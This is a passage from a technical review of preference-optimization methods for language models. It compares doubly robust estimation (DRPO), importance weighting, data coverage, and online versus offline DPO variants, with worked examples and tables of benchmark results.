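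The DRPO and PPO bounds assume bounded rewards and a policy class that contains the best policy. DPO's bound needs stronger conditions, including that the class contains a policy whose implicit reward is the true reward. That condition excludes the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues found in DPO.

The comparison also leaves out how far the policy has moved. Let M be the largest allowed ratio. In the proofs, M multiplies DRPO's product term and, up to a logarithm, its √(v/n) term, whereas only √M multiplies PPO's reward error. Xu and colleagues treat M as a constant and omit it from the main results, but M can be very large for text. A 200-token response reaches a ratio of 10,000 if its tokens become 4.7% more likely on average. At M = 10,000, DRPO's product term is smaller than PPO's term only if the relative error in the reference policy's response probabilities is below about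 1%. Developers can meet that condition if they sampled the pairs from their own model, but not if they use a dataset like UltraFeedback.

Double robustness also concerns only the accuracy of the estimate, and the win rate being estimated still depends on the reference policy. When preferences are inconsistent, as in the earlier IPO example, even a perfect estimate can favor a response that loses a head-to-head vote.

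### How DRPO trains a policy

DRPO needs the labelled pairs, a preference model, a reference policy and fresh responses from the policy being trained. For each prompt in a batch, the algorithm combines three terms:

1. It samples two or three responses from the current policy, and the preference model compares each with a logged response. The policy gradient then makes responses with a high estimated win rate more likely.
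2. It computes the residual of the preference model on the logged pair and multiplies it by the clipped importance weight of a logged response. Each pair enters in both orders, so both responses get an update.
3. It subtracts a KL penalty with β = 0.04, estimated from the fresh responses.

If the preference model gives complementary probabilities to the two orders of a pair, the gradient of the second term before clipping is

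½ (1 − ĝ(y⁺, y⁻)) (w(y⁺) ∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − w(y⁻) ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x)).

This resembles the DPO gradient, because 1 − ĝ equals σ(−m) under a Bradley–Terry preference model. But here m is the reward model's margin, so the factor stays fixed while the policy learns. The two responses also have separate weights, whereas WPO and IS-DPO use one weight for the whole pair.

Xu and colleagues clip the ratio of a whole response to between 0.04 and 2.5. They treat the clipped ratio as a constant in the gradient, so a response outside the range still gets an update, unlike under PPO's rule. This range is narrow for a whole response, since a 128-token summary reaches the upper limit when its tokens become just 0.7% more likely on average. If log-weights are normally distributed, as in the earlier calculation of effective sample sizes, clipping at a KL divergence of 2 nats per response changes 34% of the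 logged responses' weights and lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.48. At 10 nats, it changes 94% of the weights and lowers the average to 0.08. Far from the reference policy, DRPO therefore becomes close to on-policy training against a preference model, with only a weak correction from the old labels.

### Experiments with DRPO

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimate itself on film reviews from the IMDb dataset. They evaluated a DPO-trained policy, using a sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model and the base model before fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. The table gives root mean squared errors for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points of win rate, converted from the published mean squared errors.

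| Preference model | Reference policy | 500 samples | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 15.8 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| Right | Wrong | 25.9 | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 51.5 | 26.3 | 21.4 |

Having one correct model clearly helps. But the error in the second row levels off at about 13 points, although in theory it should keep falling. The likely cause is a cap of 100 on the weights, which keeps them from fully correcting the random preference model.

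In the third row, the preference model is exact, so the direct estimate alone would have an error of at most 0.9 points with 3,000 samples, because it averages numbers between 0 and 1. Adding residuals with wrong weights raised the error to 9.2 points. Even an exact model has noisy residuals, because it predicts a probability and each label is 0 or 1, and large weights magnify that noise.

The experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR summaries and Qwen2.5-1.5B on Anthropic's HH dialogues, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. One version of DRPO used the same Bradley–Terry reward model as PPO, and the other used a general preference model that allows inconsistent preferences. Both versions beat DPO and PPO on TL;DR. On HH, the general version did best, while the Bradley–Terry version won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO.

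Their conference slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, add more baselines. The table's second column gives DRPO's win rate in direct comparisons on TL;DR. The third gives each method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on HH, measured against the model before preference training.

| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, TL;DR | Win rate against starting model, HH |
|---|---|---|
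| DRPO | – | 86.4% |
| DPO | – | 83.9% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| CPO | 90.0% | 73.6% |

DRPO's advantage depends on the task. It beat Dr. DPO easily on TL;DR but scored almost six points lower on AlpacaEval after training on HH. Xu and colleagues attribute the strong TL;DR results to robustness, because the reference policy came from different training data than the responses. If that were the whole explanation, methods that don't use the reference policy should also do well on TL;DR. ORPO, which has no reference policy, came closest to DRPO. But CPO, which replaces the reference policy with a uniform one, lost 90% of comparisons.

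DRPO's lead over PPO may also come from the difference in their objectives. PPO maximizes the reward model's score, which can keep rising, and on HH it tended to repeat high-scoring tokens. DRPO maximizes a win probability, which can't exceed 1. If the reward model overrates a response by 5 against equally good alternatives, PPO gains 5 units of reward, but DRPO's estimated win rate only rises from 50% to 99%. Running DRPO without the residual term would show how much of its lead comes from double robustness, but the listed baselines don't include that test. On HH, the preference models also trained on the same dataset as DRPO, apparently without the split that the theory requires.

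### When two wrong models are worse than one

The best-known objection to doubly robust estimation is Kang and Schafer's argument in *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) that two wrong models are not necessarily better than one. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the doubly robust estimate in their simulations could be even more erratic than either simple method. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) calls this failure double fragility.

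The two-response example can show this too. Suppose the developer estimates that the reference policy writes A 20% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The weights become 4.5 and 0.125. With the preference model again at 60%, the correction is 0.109 and the doubly robust estimate is 0.649. Its error is 0.069, compared with 0.040 for the direct estimate. The weighted estimate has a far larger error than either, giving an impossible win rate of 137%. The correction makes the direct estimate worse whenever the estimated share of A is below about 27% or above 90%. Below 27%, the corrected estimate overshoots the truth by more than the direct estimate falls short of it, and above 90% the correction has the wrong sign.

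Robins and three co-authors objected in the *Comment* that Kang and Schafer's example unusually favored the outcome model. According to *Rejoinder* (2008), they considered the example's misspecified linear regression so close to the truth that it was almost certain to perform best. They also reversed the roles of the observed and missing cases in the simulation, which Kang and Schafer acknowledged was instructive. So the choice of method depends on which model the developer trusts more. When pairs come from the developer's own earlier policy, the reference probabilities are known almost exactly and the residuals are useful. When the source of the pairs is unknown, a good preference model may do better alone.

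### Clipping the weights or switching to the model

Clipping distorts the weights, so a correct reference policy is no longer enough to make the estimate converge to the true value. The estimate still converges if the preference model is correct.

To see the trade-off, suppose the reference policy writes A 10% of the time and the new policy writes it 99% of the time. Raters again prefer A to B 70% of the time, and the preference model predicts 60%. The weight of A is 9.9 and the true win rate is 0.678. The typical errors in the table are root mean squared errors.

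| Estimate | With unlimited data | Typical error, 100 pairs | Typical error, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.589 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Weighted, exact weights | 0.678 | 0.169 | 0.054 |
| Doubly robust, exact weights | 0.678 | 0.098 | 0.031 |
| Doubly robust, weights clipped to 0.04–2.5 | 0.611 | 0.071 | 0.067 |

The residuals are smaller than the labels, so they reduce noise even though the model is wrong. Clipping the weights gives the smallest error with 100 pairs, but the exact weights do better with 1,000, and clipping removes only a quarter of the model's bias.

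Switching is another way to limit the noise. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) points out that when rewards are noisy, large weights can give doubly robust estimates high variance even if the reward model is perfect. Its SWITCH-DR estimator therefore applies the doubly robust correction only to actions whose weights are below a threshold and uses only the model for the rest. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that the simpler Switch estimator, which combines the model with plain importance weighting, has the best possible worst-case error up to a constant factor when there are no contexts. The best threshold depends on the sample size, and with enough data the estimator becomes ordinary importance sampling.

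In preference optimization, a response has a large weight because the policy now produces it much more often than the reference policy did. Switching therefore relies on the preference model for exactly the responses on which that model had the least training data. In the last example, a threshold of 2.5 would remove the correction for A, which makes up 99% of the new policy's output, and return the estimate to about 0.589. Switching makes sense when the weights are so large that a few labels would determine the estimate, or when the model has been checked on similar responses.

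A developer can also use the data to choose how much to rely on the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes MAGIC, a method for sequences of decisions. MAGIC blends the model's estimate with doubly robust estimates that use weights for only part of the sequence. It chooses the blend with the lowest estimated mean squared error. For text, this could mean using the exact weights for the first few dozen tokens and a model's prediction for the rest of the response. The error estimate would be unreliable if the data lacked the responses that the new policy favors.

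### Long responses and missing coverage

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared 13 estimators on ranking five language-model policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful, using complete responses to 4,961 prompts. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 supplied labels that stood in for expert judgments, and a cheaper model scored every response. The study used a small share of the GPT-5 labels to calibrate the cheaper model's scores.

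| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-normalized importance weights | 38% |
| Stabilized importance weights, calibrated scores | 47% |
| Doubly robust | 94.1% |
| Direct, calibrated scores | 94.4% |

Here the direct method sampled fresh responses from each policy and averaged their calibrated scores. The doubly robust method added reweighted residuals and did no better. Landesberg and Narayan had expected it to outperform the direct method, and they conclude that the residuals contributed noise.

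Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80%, but rankings based on the weights remained close to chance. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the region that contained 90% of a new policy's typical output, and stabilizing the weights can't add responses to that region. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. For a copy of the policy that generated the data, every weight should have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but it was only 26%.

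The direct method overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on average because it was calibrated on ordinary responses. Residuals from the old policy's responses would do little to correct this error, since the old policy rarely produced unhelpful ones. Landesberg and Narayan propose labeling a small sample of the new policy's responses and checking whether the residuals average to zero. These residuals all have a weight of 1, so adding their average to the direct estimate corrects it without any probability ratios.

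### Using the preference model to reduce noise

Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) also avoids ratios between the new policy and the old one. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from an ordinary preference loss, such as DPO's. For each logged pair, they subtract the expected loss under an auxiliary preference model's label probabilities. They then add the expected loss, under the same model's probabilities, on new pairs sampled from the reference policy.

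If the reference policy is correct, the two changes cancel on average, so they affect the noise but not the optimum with unlimited data. A dataset may happen to contain too many pairs of one kind, and the freshly sampled pairs compensate for this. Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO lowers the variance when the main model is misspecified and the auxiliary model is accurate. When the main model is well specified, there is no gain in large samples, because the average gradient of every pair is zero at the optimum and it doesn't matter which pairs the dataset contains.

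VRPO therefore finds the best fit for the reference policy's pairs more precisely. Unlike an importance weight, it doesn't adjust that fit for the current policy's responses, even if a different fit would be better for them.

In tests on HH with GPT as the judge, VRPO won 78–81% of comparisons with DPO across five sampling temperatures, and 53–64% of those with Dr. DPO. In the AlpacaEval comparison from the earlier table, it scored 93.0%, ahead of Dr. DPO at 92.2% and DRPO at 86.4%. VRPO used a hinge loss, but DPO with the same loss scored only 80.6%, so the loss doesn't explain the gain. On TL;DR, where the reference policy didn't match the data, VRPO beat DPO by a smaller margin.

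The extra pairs are a more plausible alternative explanation. VRPO trains on new responses labelled by a general preference model, and none of the nine baselines does. Running DPO on the original pairs plus the same model-labelled pairs would show whether subtracting the expected loss matters or the additional data is enough.

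## Reweighted old pairs compared with newly sampled ones

A weight changes how much a logged response counts. New samples can also add responses that the log doesn't contain, but they need new labels and let the policy influence its own training data.

### Coverage

Coverage is the degree to which the data contain the responses that a trained policy may produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it for pairs sampled from π_ref. Global coverage means that, for every policy π in the family, every prompt and every response,

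π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C.

Local coverage requires this only of policies within a set KL divergence of π_ref, so its constant can be smaller. The ratio is the importance weight of one response, so C is also the largest weight a response can have.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while on-policy training with a KL penalty needs only local coverage. Suppose π_ref writes responses 1 and 2 each half the time and never writes response 3, and raters like the first two equally. The DPO loss depends only on how the policy divides probability between responses 1 and 2. A policy that writes the three responses 50%, 50% and 0% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes them 5%, 5% and 90% of the time. Multiplying the loss on every pair by 100 still gives the two policies equal losses.

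On-policy training breaks the tie because response 3 appears in the policy's own samples and incurs the KL penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R/β. This guarantee requires new responses but no new labels.

The two conditions differ most clearly when π_ref gives a response zero probability. If π_ref gives it a probability of one in a million, a policy within a KL limit of 1 nat can still raise that to about 9.5%. The local constant is then at least 95,000, compared with a million for the global one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be very large.

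HyPO runs DPO on logged pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. On TL;DR summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model won 50.5% of comparisons when trained with HyPO and 44.4% when trained with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 nats with HyPO and 69 with DPO. Part of the benefit of new samples therefore comes from regularization alone, though HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results.

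DPO can raise the probability of a response that never appears in the log. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, but the theorem doesn't hold for a model that shares parameters between responses. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the policy's scores are linear in these features. Suppose the log compares only responses 2 and 3, and raters prefer response 2. Training then raises the first parameter and lowers the second. If the policy starts out uniform and each parameter moves by 1, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the unlogged response becomes more likely and the preferred response becomes less likely.

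The policy has generalized well if response 1 is the best of the three, but the same data have made it worse if response 1 is the worst. In that second case, no positive weight on the logged pairs reverses the direction of that change. Telling the two cases apart requires a label on response 1.

### Comparisons with the same loss

The best-known controlled comparison is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). It used the IPO loss for both the offline and online methods and changed only the source of the responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human raters. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method trained a preference model of the same size as the policy on those pairs, then used it to label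 the policy's own responses, so it received no extra information from the 11-billion-parameter model.

At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online method generally had the higher win rate. Its peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, although Tang and colleagues tuned only the offline method's settings. To test whether coverage explained this, they saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them. This closed most of the gap only on the Chat Arena dataset. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm. Training offline on pairs from the final online policy didn't help much either, even though their responses were much better than the original ones.

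Coverage alone doesn't fully explain these results. The order of the data also matters, because a pair sampled late in the online run is far off-policy for a model that is just starting to train. Importance weights could in principle correct for this, and the shuffled dataset suits them unusually well because it contains responses from every stage of training. Tang and colleagues didn't try them, but a weighted run on the shuffled pairs would directly test whether weights can replace fresh sampling when coverage is good.

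*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how fresh the samples need to be. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. A reward model labelled the chat responses and a program checked the mathematics answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems. Each column comes from separate training runs.

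| Method | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO | 100 | – | 58.9% |
| DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO | 5 | 78.7% | – |
| DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 58.1% |

The offline pairs all came from the starting model. Refreshing the pairs every 10 updates recovered nearly all of the benefit without importance weights. With 100 updates between refreshes, training on chat was unstable.

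The runs in the chat comparison also differ in how much data they use, not only in how fresh it is. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, with 32 updates per full pass. The offline run therefore reused the same responses many times, while the other runs kept getting new ones. Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset avoids this problem.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the advantage of newly sampled pairs to better coverage as training proceeds. If a batch is large enough, the policy trained on it is closer to the target policy, so its samples cover the target better and make the next batch more informative. Under Bradley–Terry preferences and a linear policy family that contains the target, the number of labels that on-policy training needs to reach an error of e grows as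 log(1/e). For any method limited to pairs from the starting policy, the number grows as 1/e² in the worst case. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 100 times as many labels offline, but only a fixed number of additional rounds on-policy.

The offline limit applies to every weighting of those pairs. But the fast on-policy rate can last only while poor coverage is the main source of error, because label noise alone leaves an error of about 1/√n with n labels, however well the developer chooses the responses.

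On-policy sampling is also limited by what the policy produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. A response with a probability of one in a million is as rare in the first new batch as in the old data. Finding it requires a different source, such as a stronger model or a deliberately varied sampler.

### Setting the share of old and new pairs

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, use one learned weight both to choose which prompts get new responses and to balance the old and new pairs. Their method, MetaAPO, works as follows:

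1. It computes ℓ = log σ(βh_θ) for each old pair, which is higher when the policy agrees with the label.
2. A small neural network turns ℓ into a weight w between 0 and 1.
3. With probability 1 − w, the policy writes eight new responses to the prompt. A reward model picks the best and the worst as a new pair.
4. The policy trains on both pairs, with weight w on the old pair's loss and 1 − w on the new pair's loss.
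5. Every eight updates, the network itself trains to minimize the same weighted loss.

The published algorithm skips prompts that get no new responses in a round. An old pair with w = 0.9 therefore has only a 10% chance of being used, and its average influence is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a pair with w = 0.5. So the algorithm usually skips prompts whose old pairs have high weights.

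The network's training objective also gives more weight to whichever pair the policy already fits better. Because the loss is linear in w, the best weight for any given ℓ is 0 or 1, unless the two losses are equal on average. Intermediate weights come from the network's limited flexibility and short training.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback. Its second column gives the share of prompts that received new labelled responses, and each row below MetaAPO changes one part of the method.

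| Method | New labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 100% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| MetaAPO | 58% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Both losses weighted 0.5 | 67% | 37.7% | 39.2% |
| New responses for every prompt | 100% | 42.0% | 40.2% |
| New responses if ℓ is below a threshold | 53% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| New responses for a random half | 50% | 38.5% | 37.3% |

Offline DPO scored 25.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 28.9% on Arena-Hard. The 42% saving in annotation refers to reward-model labels, and it came with better results than online DPO. The weights seem to matter, since equal weights lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score below that of online DPO. A simple threshold did almost as well as the learned sampling rule on AlpacaEval 2, but not on Arena-Hard. Yang and colleagues do not report how much these results varied between seeds.

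*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) mixes off-policy and on-policy tokens within each response. A stronger model writes the first few tokens and the policy writes the rest. The prefix length therefore acts as a mixing weight. If the policy samples at its normal temperature, only the prefix is off-policy, so an exact importance weight would involve two to eight token ratios instead of hundreds.

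Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it on the best and worst of five responses, with Qwen2.5-72B as the stronger model. The table's third column gives the average WPO weight, which is higher for text that the policy is more likely to generate.

| Source of the responses | Reward | WPO weight | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
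| Short prefix, continued by the policy | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Stronger model's answer, rewritten by the policy | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

A short prefix gave most of the gain in reward and hardly lowered the WPO weight. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates for InCo-DPO but used published settings for the on-policy baseline.

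Replacing the DPO loss with WPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.3 points on the rewritten answers and by 1.2 points on the continued ones. This fits the idea that weighting helps more when responses are further from the policy. On Llama-3-8B, however, WPO scored much lower than DPO on the continued answers (37.4% compared with 50.6%), so the benefit doesn't hold for every model.

Newly sampled pairs aren't always better than old ones. Wang and colleagues found that a Mistral model with little earlier post-training did better when trained on pairs from the stronger model than on pairs of its own responses. Its responses were probably too weak for the benefit of new sampling to compensate.

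### Chosen and rejected responses

Pan and colleagues separately measured how much the quality of the chosen and rejected responses matters. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the chosen response was always the best of the five, changing the rejected response from the worst to progressively better ones lowered the AlpacaEval score from 36.5% to 33.6%. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen response raised the score from 25.8% to 36.5%.

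The score gap between the two responses mattered less than the quality of the chosen one. Training on two datasets with almost the same average gap gave results of 33.0% and 24.3%, and the dataset with better chosen responses gave the higher result. When the chosen responses were identical, a larger gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. A weight based on the score gap alone, like the quality weight in Uni-DPO, doesn't distinguish an excellent answer paired with a good one from a mediocre answer paired with a bad one.

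This seems to contradict the finding by Zhou and colleagues that weighting by the rejected response alone works about as well as full WPO, but their weight measures how likely the policy is to write a response, not how good it is. Pan and colleagues also found that the source of the rejected response matters. When they mixed in on-policy rejected responses as 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. The two studies are compatible if the policy needs good examples to imitate and rejected responses that resemble its own mistakes.

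The theory that Pan and colleagues offer doesn't by itself favor the chosen side. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π⁺ and π⁻, they show that the best DPO policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · (π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x))^(1/β).

Doubling how often a response is chosen has the same effect as halving how often it is rejected. The asymmetry between chosen and rejected responses comes from how developers change the data. Replacing one bad rejected response with another changes π⁻ mainly where π⁺ is already small, so it hardly affects the good responses.

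Evidence on the best way to pick a pair is less consistent. Pan and colleagues cite Khaki and colleagues (2024), who found that pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. They also cite two studies that favor moderate gaps over large ones. In the online runs by Feng and colleagues, training on ordinary pairs from the current policy produced a higher reward than training on best-and-worst pairs, but moved the policy further from the reference. Extreme pairs may therefore help mostly because picking the best of several responses improves the chosen one.

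### When the policy shapes its next dataset

Repeated sampling creates a feedback loop, since the responses that the policy favors now become the data that determine what it favors next. Chen and colleagues model this with IPO. If π_t is the policy after round t, the next policy is

π_(t+1)(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α π_ref(i)^(1−α) exp((Pμ_t)_i / β), with μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀.

Here λ is the share of samples from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source π₀. α controls how closely the reference follows the policy. It is 0 when the reference is fixed and 1 when each round uses the previous policy as its reference. As before, (Pμ_t)_i is the win rate of response i against responses drawn from μ_t.

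A developer can run this loop on a fixed dataset if it contains every response. Weighting the dataset's pairs by importance weights for π_t gives the same μ_t as sampling from π_t. With unlimited data, recomputing the weights each round gives the same sequence of policies as drawing new samples.

Chen and colleagues prove three results:

- The policy converges to a single limit from any starting point if α + λ‖P − ½‖ / (2β) < 1. The norm measures the overall strength of the preferences.
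- With three responses that beat each other in a cycle, each with probability ½ + a, an even split is unstable if α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1. With π_ref and π₀ both uniform, a policy that starts near the even split then oscillates.
- If the responses have a strict, strongly transitive order, the policy collapses onto the best one when α = 1. When α and λ are below 1, the policy can come arbitrarily close to collapse as λ / (β(1 − α)) grows.

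Two examples with three responses, A, B and C, illustrate the outcomes. In the ordered case, raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 73% and B to C 69%. In the cyclic case, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. In both cases, all samples come from the current policy (λ = 1) and the original reference is uniform. The table gives the rounded percentages of A, B and C.

| Preferences | Reference | β | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
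|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Fixed | 0.1 | 33, 33, 33 | 58, 36, 6 | 59, 36, 6 | 59, 36, 6 |
| Ordered | Previous policy | 0.1 | 33, 33, 33 | 58, 36, 6 | 72, 27, 1 | 81, 19, 0 |
| Cyclic | Fixed | 0.1 | 50, 30, 20 | 38, 11, 51 | 8, 37, 55 | 11, 81, 8 |
| Cyclic | Fixed | 0.5 | 50, 30, 20 | 35, 28, 37 | 31, 34, 35 | 33, 34, 33 |

In the first row, the policy settles at once even though the convergence condition fails, because the condition guarantees convergence but isn't necessary for it. In the second row, A reaches 99% after ten rounds, although 45% of raters prefer B to A. The moving reference causes nearly all of this increase. If every round used uniform old pairs instead of new samples, A would still reach 80% in round 3.

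In the third row, the most common response changes from A to C, then to B, and back to A in round 4, at 90%. Old data can stop this cycling. At β = 0.1, the convergence condition holds if at least 62% of the samples come from a fixed source. A larger β can also stop it, as the last row shows.

Chen and colleagues iterated the formula for 3,000 rounds on the four-response preference tables they built from HelpSteer. On the cyclic tables, the policy varied more from round to round as α or λ/β increased. On the strongly transitive tables, the same increases almost eliminated variety in the responses. Because these experiments don't train a language model, they leave out sampling noise and generalization between responses.

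When Lanchantin and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems, online DPO was more likely to collapse to very short responses if the reference policy stayed fixed. The model by Chen and colleagues instead associates collapse with a moving reference, but it doesn't include response length, so it can't represent this failure. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that the policy's next-token choices became much less varied in every online and semi-online mathematics run, and adding a reward for variety didn't reliably prevent this.
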